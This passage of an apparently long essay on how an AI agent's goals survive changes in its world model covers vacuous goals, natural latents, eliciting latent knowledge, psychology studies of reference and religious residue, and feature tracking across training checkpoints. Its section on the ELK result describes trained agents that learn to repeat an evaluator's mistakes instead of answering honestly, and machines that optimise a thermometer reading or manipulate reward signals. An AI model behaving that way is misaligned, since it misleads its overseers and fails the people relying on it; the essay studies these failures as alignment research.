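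Beer's group also gave a test, by which a formula passes vacuously if the engineer could replace some part of it with any other formula and get the same verdict. For example, if the chip never makes a request, "every request gets a reply" passes, and so does "every request is ignored". The test works for phlogiston as well. Since phlogiston doesn't exist, "all the phlogiston stays in the jar" and "all the phlogiston leaves the jar" are both true.

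Most vacuous goals are vacuous only because of how the world happens to be. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* distinguishes specifications that are vacuous in a particular system from those that are vacuous in every system. "Let no phlogiston escape" is vacuous in our world but would be demanding in a world where Stahl's theory was true, whereas "Let no round square escape" would be vacuous in any world. Only the second kind is safe to delete, because a discovery could revive a goal of the first kind, as one revived the alchemists' goal.

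A designer could have an agent run this test on its goals before and after each change to its model. If a goal could fail under the old model but can't under the new one, the agent may have lost track of what the goal was about, and it could ask for help before acting. The test shouldn't flag the fugitive who learns that she is already over the border, because she can still walk back, so her goal can still fail. The test would miss every case in which an old term turns out to refer to more than one thing rather than to nothing, as "jade" did.

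### Acting on a remaining doubt

An agent that is certain there is no phlogiston has no reason to prefer any act, if phlogiston is all it wants. But ordinary evidence seldom justifies complete certainty, and anything short of it changes the result. Let $p$ be the probability that phlogiston exists, and let $g(a)$ be the amount the agent expects to get from act $a$ if it does. The expected utility of $a$ is

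$$EU(a) = p\,g(a) + (1-p) \times 0 = p\,g(a)$$

The agent prefers $a$ to $b$ when $p\,g(a) > p\,g(b)$. If $p$ is above zero, dividing both sides by $p$ leaves $g(a) > g(b)$, so the agent's ranking doesn't depend on how large $p$ is. An agent that gives phlogiston an even chance of existing will rank acts the same way as one that gives it a chance of one in a trillion.

Both agents behave as if Stahl's phlogiston theory were true. Suppose that, if it were, heating charcoal would yield 3 units of phlogiston and heating sulphur would yield 2. Both agents then heat charcoal, however much evidence for oxygen they collect. The diamond maximizer that found no fundamental carbon atoms was in the same position.

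A second goal changes this. Suppose the agent also values bottled oxygen, and let $h(a)$ be the value of the oxygen it expects from act $a$, whether or not phlogiston exists. It now prefers $a$ to $b$ when

$$p\,\big(g(a) - g(b)\big) > h(b) - h(a)$$

This time $p$ doesn't cancel. Suppose a day spent looking for phlogiston is worth 1,000 if phlogiston exists and nothing otherwise, while a day spent bottling oxygen is worth 1. The agent looks for phlogiston only if $p$ is greater than one in a thousand. If $p$ is one in a billion, the search has an expected value of one millionth, so the agent bottles oxygen. The empty goal now matters only when two acts yield almost exactly the same amount of oxygen.

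An agent with several goals copes much better with losing one of them, as Tegmark's machine would have if it had also valued compassion.

This protection depends on a limit to how much phlogiston could be worth. If the agent also considers a version of the theory in which charcoal yields $10^{30}$ units, even a probability of one in a billion gives that version an expected value of $10^{21}$, which again outweighs the oxygen. De Blanc's theorem suggests that an agent that considers a very broad range of hypotheses and has an unbounded utility function will always find such versions.

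When a designer combines goals, it also matters whether rescaling comes before or after multiplying by $p$. Suppose the designer rescales the expected scores for each goal to run from 0 for the worst available act to 1 for the best. This divides the phlogiston scores by their own range, which cancels $p$ just as before, so the empty goal gets the same weight as the others at any probability above zero. Rescaling the utilities before multiplying by $p$ avoids the problem.

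A designer might also have the agent ignore any probability below some cut-off. If the agent still stores and updates the small probabilities, it can return to a goal when new evidence turns up. The cut-off is hard to choose because the agent can divide one hypothesis into many narrower ones. With a cut-off of one in a million, the agent takes account of a theory with a probability of one in a thousand. But if it splits that theory into ten thousand equally likely versions, each has a probability of one in ten million, so the agent ignores them all.

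## Which concepts carry over from one model to another

An agent that wanted only phlogiston was in trouble because nothing in its new chemistry matched the old term. A designer would like to know which of her terms will have a match in a model that nobody has built yet. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem that answers this for one class of concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned about the same environment and make the same predictions, but who explain what they see with different hidden variables. Two models can make the same predictions about everything anyone could test and still have quite different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known. In practice, people's concepts do seem to match. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list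 of things it could refer to. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to find conditions that would guarantee a match.

### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob first agree to divide their observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. These could be the two halves of a room, or what happens today and what happens tomorrow. Each agent has a hidden variable $\Lambda$ that has to satisfy a condition called mediation. Once the agent knows $\Lambda$, seeing one part gives it no further information about the other:

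$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The bias of a die is an example. Someone who doesn't know whether a die is loaded will expect more sixes after seeing a run of them. Once they know exactly how it is loaded, a run no longer changes what they expect, because the bias was the only thing connecting the early rolls with the later ones.

A variable is redundant if an agent can work out its value from either part alone, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. If someone cuts up a photograph of a red bicycle, any patch of the frame shows the colour. The colour probably doesn't mediate, since neighbouring patches also share the lighting and the line of the frame. The bias of the die mediates but is only roughly redundant, because 500 rolls give a good estimate of it but not its exact value.

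A natural latent is a variable that both mediates and is redundant.

### Why the other agent must have it too

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each uses a variable that mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. According to the theorem, Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Her variable is a function of Bob's if anyone who knows the value of his could work out the value of hers.

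The "if" half relies on redundancy. Suppose Alice's variable is the colour of a bicycle, which either half of a photograph reveals, and Bob's variable doesn't determine whether the bicycle is red or blue. Because Bob's variable mediates, the two halves are independent given its value, so his model allows some chance of a red front half with a blue back half. That chance is zero in Alice's model, and the two models make the same predictions, so Bob's variable must determine the colour.

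The "only if" half assumes that Alice's variable is a function of every variable Bob might use. Bob could use $X_1$ itself, which mediates because someone who already knows $X_1$ can't learn any more about it from $X_2$. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her variable must be a function of $X_2$ as well, which makes it redundant. Alice's variable also mediates by assumption, so it is a natural latent.

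If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each agent can work out the other's, and the two variables differ only in how they label the same values. The argument also suggests that Bob can translate between the models by applying Alice's rule $f_1$ to his own model's prediction for $X_1$. The shared observations supply the map between the two models, which De Blanc's method had to search for.

However, Bob's variable may be far more detailed than Alice's. If he uses a list of the position of every atom in the front half of the photograph, the colour is still a function of that list. Yudkowsky's programmer had to find "carbon" in a model she couldn't read. If carbon is a natural latent, she would know that some function of the model's contents picks it out, but she would still have to work out which function.

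### Measuring the error

Few useful concepts satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure how far one variable is from determining another by the conditional entropy

$$H(\Lambda \mid X) = -\sum_{x,\lambda} P(x, \lambda) \log_2 P(\lambda \mid x)$$

The conditional entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X)$ is zero if $X$ determines $\Lambda$, and one bit if an agent who knows $X$ is still as unsure of $\Lambda$ as of a fair coin toss. A variable $\Lambda$ is approximately redundant if both $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$ are below a small error $\epsilon_{red}$. If Alice's variable is approximately redundant and Bob's mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ with an error of at most $\epsilon_{med}$, then Bob's variable determines Alice's to within $\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$ bits.

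In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, meaning that they are independent once the bias is known. The median is approximately redundant, since both batches usually give the same one. If Carol sees only the second batch, her uncertainty about the first batch's median averages 0.058 bits.

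A rough check gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That range covers 6% of the possible biases, and within it the median's two values are about equally likely, so the average uncertainty about the median is about 0.06 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

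This example shows how a mediating variable determines a redundant one, but neither variable is a natural latent, because no finite batch reveals the exact bias and the median doesn't mediate between the batches. If the first batch contains 900 heads, Carol should expect about 900 in the second, but the median records only "mostly heads", which would also fit 600. The first batch contains roughly three bits of information about the second that are missing from its median.

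*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* cautions that even when a variable's conditional entropy is low, there may be no rule that gives its value with high probability. There is such a rule if the variable is discrete, like the result of a coin flip. By a standard result, the best guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the conditional entropy in bits, so a conditional entropy of 0.12 bits allows at most a 6% chance of a wrong guess.

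A translation with a small average error may still fail to preserve a goal. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of melting down on any given day. The uncertainty about whether it will is only about 0.00002 bits, so a translation with an average error of just 0.001 bits could still lose the concept of a meltdown entirely. If the agent's goal is to prevent meltdowns, its designer needs to know how well the translation works in the rare cases that matter to her.

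### Temperature

Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the detailed states of two regions some distance apart, each containing many molecules. Either region alone is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely. Once the temperature is known, the details of one region give almost no further information about the other, because chaotic collisions have scrambled them. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

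Wentworth and Lorell's theorem suggests how a goal about temperature could survive de Blanc's case, in which an agent moves from classical to quantum physics, though they don't work through that case themselves. The agent can use the readings of instruments at opposite ends of the container as its observations. It can't use the detailed states of the regions, because the classical list of positions and velocities has no exact counterpart in quantum theory. In the agent's old model, the temperature explained why the readings are correlated. If the quantum model predicts the same readings and also has a variable that explains their correlation, that variable determines the temperature. The agent can use the new model to predict what the instruments would show in each quantum state, and score the state by its old rule.

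This works only where the two theories agree. Classical physics wrongly predicts how much heat it takes to warm cold hydrogen by a degree, so the two theories predict different thermometer readings after the same amount of heating. A designer could leave out the heating and keep only the observations on which the theories agree, because the theorem doesn't require $X_1$ and $X_2$ to include everything the agents can observe. A concept can also survive where the theorem doesn't guarantee it, as temperature did when physicists went on using it for cold hydrogen.

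A room with a stove at one end is not in equilibrium, so it has no single temperature in either classical or quantum physics. An instruction to keep "the temperature of the room" at 20 degrees was therefore already unclear before quantum physics.

### When no natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists only if some feature of $X_1$ always equals some feature of $X_2$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once that feature is known. Suppose two cameras record whether a door is open, which it is half the time, and the second camera disagrees with the first at random 10% of the time. No informative feature of one recording always equals a feature of the other. If Alice uses the first camera's reading as her variable, the second leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. If she uses no variable, the recordings share about 0.53 bits of information that she hasn't explained.

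The theorem doesn't guarantee that another agent's model will include a fact that leaves only one trace, such as a patient's pain last night when her own memory is the only evidence of it. Features that last a long time are more likely to carry over. Wentworth and Lorell expect that if one part of a system's state stays constant while the rest gets scrambled, that part will be an approximate natural latent between the system's early and late states.

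The proven error bound also depends on how the agents divide up their observations, because it grows with the number of parts. For 1,000 rolls of a die, the bound is poor if each roll is a separate part and much better if the rolls are grouped into two batches of 500.

A looser kind of natural latent, in which each of the three variables $X_1$, $X_2$ and $\Lambda$ mediates between the other two, is easier to search for in data. In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof that whenever the looser kind exists, the strict kind does too, with a limited increase in error. One step of that proof was invalid, but a new, computer-checked proof appeared in August 2026. Its first version allowed the total error to grow by a factor of 1,771, so an error of 0.001 bits could become 1.8 bits, a bound too large to be useful for a yes-or-no concept.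 Later versions have brought the factor below 100, and numerical tests suggest that the true figure is around 2.

### Agents who almost agree

Alice and Bob must make exactly the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. The approximate version relaxes the other conditions but not this one. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post from the same research programme, shows why this condition is hard to relax.

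The post's example is a channel with a million-bit input and a million-bit output. Alice is nearly certain that the output copies the input, but assigns a probability of about one in a quadrillion ($2^{-50}$) to it being unrelated noise. Bob is nearly certain that it is noise and assigns the same tiny probability to it being a copy. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, since either end of the channel reveals it. Bob's is empty, because he thinks the two ends have nothing in common. Both latents satisfy the conditions almost perfectly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is only about 50 bits, yet their latents differ by a million bits.

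One reader replied that concepts may be supposed to behave this way. A short paper reporting one decisive experiment can lead neuroscientists to divide up the brain differently, though it contains far less information than a brain. The reply seems right, and "almost agree" overstates how close Alice and Bob are. Fifty bits of evidence can overcome odds of a quadrillion to one, and the two would bet very differently on what comes out of the channel.

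The post also offers a partial repair, in which the agents build their latents by redrawing each observation at random from its distribution given the others. Alice's and Bob's latents then still differ by about a million bits, but what each value implies about the channel differs by only about 100 bits on average. The post extends this to other cases with a bound it calls "mediocre", because the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

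Scientific revolutions usually change predictions, so the theorem rarely applies to a whole theory. Lavoisier and the followers of Stahl disagreed about how the weight should change when a metal turns to calx. But they agreed, for example, that a jar of air in which a candle burns brightly will also keep a mouse alive for a long time. If $X_1$ is how the candle burns in one sample from the jar and $X_2$ is how long a mouse lives in another, then the quality of the air is roughly a natural latent. Priestley thought of this quality as a lack of phlogiston and Lavoisier thought of it as the presence of oxygen, but each could work out the other's variable from his own. This may partly explain why chemists could easily agree on which jars held the same kind of air while they disagreed about combustion.

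### A match that misses the goal

The same translation gives a strange result for an agent that wants a jar of air with as much phlogiston in it as possible. "More phlogiston" in the old model corresponds to "less oxygen" in the new one, so the agent would remove the oxygen and leave mostly nitrogen. That makes sense if the person who set the goal wanted air that puts out flames, but not if he wanted to isolate the substance that makes things burn. The theorem gives a variable that takes the right values in the observations on which both models agree, but it can't be used to tell whether he cared about those values or about what he believed caused them.

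A goal also leads an agent to act, and its actions can undo the correlation that made a concept translatable. While a gas is left alone, the thermometer on its left side shows the temperature of the whole gas. If the agent holds a match to that thermometer, the reading goes up but the temperature of the gas hardly changes. Alice and Bob agreed only about what they would see, and two models can make the same predictions about that but different ones about what would happen if somebody interfered. In the discussion of the million-bit channel, a reader suggested comparing models by their predictions about interventions, and this test would suit goals better.

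### Training a machine on a concept it already has

Even if a machine's model contains the concept a designer cares about, she may be unable to train the machine to use it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) examine the case where she wants the machine to answer questions honestly, including questions whose answers she can't check. Paul Christiano and two colleagues described this problem informally in 2021.

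Friedl and colleagues represent the situation as a causal influence diagram, a network of arrows between chance events, the agent's decisions and its reward. In their first example, a machine reads temperature, rainfall and wind speed from a weather report and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so they can't reward an answer for matching it. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

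An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most likely. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes be honest and wrong. Honest answers are also truthful when the agent is capable enough and has enough information, so rewarding correct answers seems like a good way to teach honesty. In practice, developers reward the answers their evaluator judges to be correct.

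The first main result applies when the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent could learn to predict. Any agent that earns the highest possible reward will repeat those mistakes, so it learns to say what the evaluator would say. The second applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer might label every program in the training set correctly but later miss a subtle fault that someone has hidden in a new one. Throughout training, an agent would earn the same reward for saying whether a program works as for saying what the engineer would conclude, so training may produce an agent that does either.

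The second result is weaker than the title suggests. It shows that training can't *guarantee* an honest agent, but doesn't estimate how often training would produce a dishonest one. It also assumes that the training method is "indifferent" between agents that do equally well in training, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and the theorem wouldn't apply to a designer who knew that hers favoured honest agents. But Friedl and colleagues count a method as indifferent if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either agent, and it is hard to see how today's developers could rule that out. The theorem also doesn't rule out examining the agent's internals, which Friedl and colleagues suggest trying. An honest agent and an imitator of the evaluator presumably differ there.

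A more general lemma in the paper covers any two goals that training doesn't distinguish. Suppose a designer rewards a machine for keeping a greenhouse at 20 degrees, and her thermometer never fails during training. The machine may learn to care about the air temperature or about the thermometer's reading. Its model could contain a perfect concept of temperature in either case, so she can't use Wentworth and Lorell's theorem to determine which goal it has. If the thermometer later jams at 20, a machine that cares about the reading will let the plants freeze.

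Redundancy helps a little when someone trains a machine to keep a room at 20 degrees. If temperature is a natural latent, a second thermometer on the far wall will reveal it too, and the trainer can reward the machine only when both show 20. A single fault is then less likely to separate the air temperature from the readings, but the machine could still learn to aim for the two readings instead of the air temperature. The trainer has no such check on something like a patient's pain, which leaves one trace or none. The concepts with the strongest guarantee of carrying over between models also tend to be the ones people can most easily check for themselves.

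Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the real environment, and that every question refers to exactly one of them. They illustrate a hidden variable with Neptune before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A question about Vulcan would violate the assumption, because nothing in the solar system matches it. They leave such mismatches to later work, and ask what an honest answer would mean when a question is about something missing from the agent's model. If Le Verrier could ask a machine with a modern model of the solar system where Vulcan will be tonight, the helpful reply would be that there is no such planet, but they define an honest answer as the most probable value of the variable in question, and the machine has no variable for Vulcan.

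## Studies of how people treat discredited concepts and goals

Some nineteenth-century astronomers reported seeing the supposed planet Vulcan cross the face of the Sun, and a few of them had probably seen sunspots. Nearly everyone would say that Vulcan never existed, rather than that it existed and was a sunspot, but people disagree about other cases. Since the 1990s, psychologists and philosophers have asked ordinary speakers about such cases, and their answers are evidence about whether the person who set a goal had one definite thing in mind. Other psychologists have studied people who leave a religion, who may lose the beliefs that supported many of their goals.

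### The catoblepas

Medieval writers described the catoblepas as a bull-like animal with a head so heavy that it always hung down. No animal fits that description, but in a story that philosophers have used in experiments, the writers had seen wildebeest and misdescribed them. If a word refers to whatever fits its description, then catoblepas never existed, but if it refers to whatever its first users saw, then catoblepas are wildebeest and do exist.

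Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argued in *Ambiguous Reference* (2016) that both answers can be right. Participants' answers varied with the context, and some seemed to contradict themselves. The researchers concluded that words for natural kinds have two readings, and that the conversation determines which one applies.

In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, Devitt and Porter (2021) hoped to show that these messy results came from how researchers had asked their questions. They rewrote the story to make the catoblepas sound less like a myth, and recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay.

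| Task | Participants | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest what textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas | 80 | 30 implied that they existed, 23 that they didn't, 27 were unclear or irrelevant |
| Judge "Catoblepas were real animals that were falsely described" | 38 | 34 said true |
| Judge "Catoblepas did not really exist" | 40 | 33 said true |
| Judge both statements, one after the other | 62 | 31 contradicted themselves |
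| Say which of two such statements is true, seeing both together | 40 | 22 chose existence, 16 chose non-existence, 2 chose both |

People who judged only one statement mostly agreed with it, whichever one they saw, and 92% of them rated their confidence at 7 or more out of 10. When both statements appeared together, only two people accepted both, but asking them "which" was true may have discouraged that answer. One person who wrote a free answer asserted both: "They were actually wildebeasts so there is no such thing as Catoblepas."

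Devitt and Porter had expected to vindicate the causal theory of reference, but they gave up the idea that a single theory fits all such words. They also came to doubt the experiments, including their own, because participants had met the word "catoblepas" only a minute earlier and may not have been competent to use it. That is a good reason not to draw conclusions about familiar words like "water", but the results may still be relevant to a machine carrying out an old instruction, since it too may have only a few documents that use the word.

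*Fake gnus!* (2021) denies that the experiments support two meanings. It cites Kripke's test for ambiguity, under which a word probably isn't ambiguous if no language uses separate words for its supposed meanings. "Bank", for example, has two unrelated meanings in English, and we would expect other languages to use separate words for them. The test is weaker when the meanings are closely related. "Book" can mean a physical object or the work printed in it, and it wouldn't be surprising if many languages used one word for both.

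### Liquids that look like water

Putnam's Twin Earth story, about a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O, has the advantage of using a word people already know. In *Water is and is not H2O* (2020), Tobia, Newman and Knobe gave 600 people a story about a lookalike of water, gold or a tiger. Participants could say that it was the real thing, that it wasn't, or that it was in one sense but ultimately wasn't in another. Most of the 391 who passed both comprehension checks chose the two-sense answer or said it wasn't the real thing. For water, 54% chose the two-sense answer, 25% said the liquid wasn't water and 21% said it was. When the liquid didn't look or taste like water either, 81% said it simply wasn't water.

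Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that the two-sense answer might just be a polite way of saying that the liquid is loosely called "water" or that it is a borderline case. For example, a man who is five foot eleven is in a sense tall and in a sense not, but "tall" doesn't have two meanings. In a second experiment, participants rated their agreement with each half of the answer separately, on a scale from 1 to 7. They agreed only mildly with either half, averaging 4.7 for "there's a sense in which it is water" (or gold, or a tiger) and 4.4 for the negative half.

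Devitt and Porter report that in an earlier experiment, by Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja (2009), only 17% of participants chose the explicitly ambiguous answer, "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no". Tobia and colleagues asked people, in their ambiguous option, to think about "what it really means to be water", which may have made it sound like the thoughtful choice.

Haukioja has since worked on studies with differing results. *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) found in three experiments that ordinary speakers treat both appearance and underlying nature as central. For *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), Haukioja and colleagues gave 600 participants stories about newly discovered lookalikes, with three different sets of questions. The results didn't confirm the two-meanings view and were consistent with underlying nature being all that counts. We can't yet say how most people classify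 Twin Earth's liquid, and their answers seem to depend a good deal on how researchers ask.

The finding that matters most for goals is that whether people apply a concept can depend on the purpose at hand. Tobia and colleagues told some participants that a university had to supply students with water for a science exam, and others that a town required approval before anyone made a pool of water at home. Participants were more willing to count the Twin Earth liquid as water under the town's rule. Similarly, people were more willing to use the word "salmon" for salmon with modified genes, which looked and tasted ordinary, at a farmer's market than in a laboratory. A group of 193 graduate students, most of them at four elite American universities, showed the same pattern as people recruited online.

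An assistant that knows why somebody wants water can therefore guess better whether the lookalike will do, but perhaps not much better. In these experiments, context accounted for only about 4% to 7% of the variation in people's ratings. Most of the disagreement was between people who had read the same story with the same purpose.

Some of that disagreement comes from what people know. In 1994 the psychologist Barbara Malt found that people thought tea was 91% H₂O and salt water only 83%, though they would call only the salt water "water". Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated her experiments with Italian chemists and laypeople, and found that chemical composition mattered more to the chemists. They also describe a study by Machery and colleagues in ten countries. Indian and Indonesian participants in that study gave less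 weight than Americans to the chemistry of a water lookalike, but more weight to the hidden nature of a lemon that had come to resemble an orange. A chemist and a layperson could therefore give a machine the same instruction about water and disagree about whether the machine had carried it out. These studies compare different people, though, so they don't show how one person's goal changes when she learns chemistry.

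### Whether the author meant one thing

Nichols and colleagues point out that "There is water in the Hoover dam" is true on either reading of "water", so someone who says it need not intend one reading over the other. Similarly, someone who sets a goal need not intend one reading of it until a case arises where the readings differ. This suggests that there may be no earlier intention for a machine to recover.

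The catoblepas experiments fit this suggestion but can't establish it. A nearly even split among participants could mean that nobody had a definite meaning for the word, or that each person had one but their meanings differed. The 31 people who contradicted themselves count against the second explanation. But nearly everyone who saw both statements together picked one, and we can't tell whether these people were reporting what the word already meant to them or deciding on the spot.

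A machine that asks the author only "Were catoblepas real animals?" will probably get a yes, as it would if it asked the opposite question. It would do better to present both possibilities together and treat the reply as a decision that the author may later want to revise.

Participants in these experiments answered questions about words, and they might answer differently about goals. One could tell participants that a zoo had ordered a catoblepas and ask whether the zoo should pay for the wildebeest that arrived. The zoo might refuse even if its director agreed that catoblepas were wildebeest all along, since it may already have wildebeest.

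### People who leave a religion

A woman who works in a soup kitchen because God commands charity loses her stated reason for going if she stops believing in God. Unlike Tegmark's soul-saving machine, she may carry on anyway. Psychologists call what persists after someone leaves a religion "religious residue".

In *Religious residue*, published in 2021, Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues compared people who were religious, people who used to be and people who never had been, using nationally representative samples from the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. On the whole, the formerly religious fell between the other two groups in their thoughts, feelings and behaviour. So what distinguishes religious people seems to fade only partly after they leave religion.

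An average between the two groups doesn't show that each person kept part of her old outlook, because some may have kept nearly all of it and others almost none. People who leave may also have been less devout than those who stay, and so already in the middle before they left. Following the same people over time solves much of this second problem.

The researchers also studied volunteering. According to Young, a writer for the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, people who lost their religion were more likely to keep volunteering than to stop. That is evidence of persistence, but it doesn't show that leaving religion made no difference. For example, if 60 of 100 volunteers who left their church were still volunteering a few years later, compared with 85 of 100 who stayed, most leavers would have continued, but at a lower rate than those who stayed.

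Negative religious beliefs can also persist after people leave a religion, and Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024) studied these in *To Hell With the Devil*. People who hold such beliefs may not have completely abandoned the old ontology. A man who gives hell a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing and thinks it would be infinitely bad still has a reason to avoid it, just as the agent with a slight belief in phlogiston still had a reason to heat charcoal.

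Leaving a religion doesn't always involve a change of belief. The Templeton Foundation's *Here's how religion imprints us even when we walk away* describes people who stop believing in God, people who want to believe but feel no connection, people who no longer live by the rules, and people who leave a particular community. After the 2016 American election, for example, some people stopped calling themselves evangelicals but still believed in God. Only those who stop believing have had anything like an ontological crisis. *Religious residue* groups people by whether they identify as religious, so its "formerly religious" group can include all four kinds.

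Even when belief has gone, several things could keep the woman at the soup kitchen:

- She may have rebound her goal, so that "serve God" now means "serve other people".
- She may have wanted to feed hungry people all along, with God's command as a second reason.
- Tuesday evenings at the kitchen may be a habit.
- Her friends may work there.
- She may think of herself as a person who volunteers, an explanation that Young raises and that applies to people who were never religious as well.

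Seeing what she does when circumstances change would help separate these explanations. If the kitchen closes and she looks for another way to help strangers, habit and friendship explain little. Rebinding explains little if she follows her friends to a bowling club. The first two explanations are harder to tell apart because both predict that she will look for another kitchen. A researcher would need to know what she cared about before she stopped believing, and her memory of that may have changed along with her beliefs.

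Anyone can tell whether ore has been smelted or hungry people have been fed without the theory behind the goal, but recognising whether someone has done penance for their sins requires the religion. The persistence of volunteering is therefore little evidence of what happens to goals that nobody can describe without the religion.

Some attitudes tied to a belief also appear in people who may never have held it. Bownds (2025), in *Belief in belief, like religion, is a cross-cultural human universal*, reports a study by Gervais and colleagues in which even atheists in nonreligious societies showed an intuitive preference for religious belief over atheism. An atheist raised by atheists had no religious goal to rebind, so she presumably absorbed the preference from the people around her. Some of the attitudes that former believers seem to keep from their old beliefs may also have come from the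 people around them.

### Working out what someone else wants

An observer who tries to infer a goal from behaviour can go wrong by assuming that the other person sees the world as he does. Suppose a hiker takes the long way round a wall that has a gap in it. Before she set out, the observer thought there was a 20% chance that she wanted the view from the long path and an 80% chance that she just wanted to arrive. If he assumes that she knew about the gap, her detour proves that she wanted the view. If he gives her an even chance of having missed it, the probability that she wanted the view is only one third:

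$$P(\text{view} \mid \text{detour}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Sunayana Rane and colleagues analysed this type of error in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023). They showed that a machine that ignores differences in concepts can systematically misjudge what a person values, and proposed that machines infer concepts and values together. In line with this proposal, human participants in their experiments considered which concepts an agent was using when it acted.

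People's ability to do this is encouraging, but the observer in the hiking example has an easy task because he can see the gap himself and has only two possibilities to consider. A hiker who stayed away from the wall because she thought it was sacred would mislead him, since he hasn't considered that idea.

Learning someone's concepts also isn't enough to know what she would want if those concepts changed. We can be fairly sure that a hiker in a hurry would use the gap if she knew about it. But an assistant that correctly inferred that Priestley was trying to remove phlogiston from air would still have to find out whether a jar of oxygen would satisfy him.

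### From people to machines

Former believers have many goals, and most of these, such as doing their jobs and raising their children, never depended on their religion. Their continued volunteering is therefore poor evidence of how an agent with a single goal would behave, though it is better evidence for an agent with many overlapping goals.

Bodies also keep some human goals stable. A woman who learns that hunger depends on hormones still wants dinner, because she gets hungry every day whatever she believes about hunger. A reward signal might work similarly in a machine, but de Blanc rejected such signals because an agent may learn to manipulate them. People also manipulate their bodies' signals, with painkillers and sweeteners, though their bodies limit how far they can do so.

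Other people help settle what a goal means after a discovery. A jade carver who delivered the new stone would soon learn whether his customers accepted it, and the woman at the soup kitchen can talk to others who have lost their faith. A machine that revised its model and acted on it within hours would get no such feedback unless its designers made it wait.

Designers can save a copy of the machine before its model changes and later ask the copy about a doubtful case, an option no former believer has. The copy would still have its original goal, but someone would first have to explain the case to it in its old concepts.

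## Evidence from trained AI systems

Developers already save copies of a neural network, called checkpoints, at intervals during its training. By comparing checkpoints, researchers can watch concepts form and fade inside the system, which they can't do with the mind of a historical scientist such as Priestley.

Experiments on a model's representations, stated preferences and behaviour don't directly measure what its goal means. Suppose a dietitian tells a hospital's language model to keep sugar out of a patient's meals, and the model then learns about maltodextrin, a starch product that food labels don't count as sugar but that raises blood glucose quickly. The model might form an internal representation of maltodextrin, say when asked that it would rather serve a meal without it, or stop ordering products that contain it. But whether "sugar" in the instruction covers maltodextrin depends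 mainly on what the dietitian wanted.

### Concepts that come and go during training

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tracked features in three small language models as the models learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. Features are patterns of activity inside a network that respond to one kind of input, such as plural nouns. Researchers often find them by training a second, simpler network to rebuild the first one's activity from a dictionary of patterns. Two checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) would normally get two unrelated dictionaries, so Bayazit and colleagues trained a "crosscoder", which uses a single dictionary of 16,384 features for several checkpoints. They then estimated how much worse each checkpoint would be at choosing the right verb with a feature switched off.

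In a model called Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of a word). Accuracy then stayed level until 286 billion tokens, but the features kept changing, which someone monitoring only accuracy would have missed. At 1 billion tokens, the important features included a detector for the letters "-ans" in words like "vans". A detector for nouns like "students" and "bloggers" had become important by 4 billion tokens, and one for nouns made from verbs, such as "performance", by 286 billion.

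Features also merged in BLOOM, a model trained on many languages. Early in training it had separate detectors for relative pronouns in different languages, and later a single detector responded to "who", "that" and the Spanish "que". The merging was uneven and incomplete. The overlap in features between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly before it rose, and most of what Hindi shared with the other languages was punctuation.

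A feature that "disappears" in this study has stopped mattering for verb agreement, though the network may still represent the concept. Bayazit and colleagues also acknowledge that naming features is partly subjective and that their estimates don't strictly prove causation.

These changes had no effect on the models' training objective, which was to predict the next token, because the training program calculated the score from the text without reference to the models' concepts. Earlier work on AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, has the same limitation as evidence about goals. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported when and where various human chess concepts appeared in AlphaZero's network during training. The rules of chess determined whether AlphaZero had won, regardless of how its concepts changed.

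### Whether larger models come to share concepts

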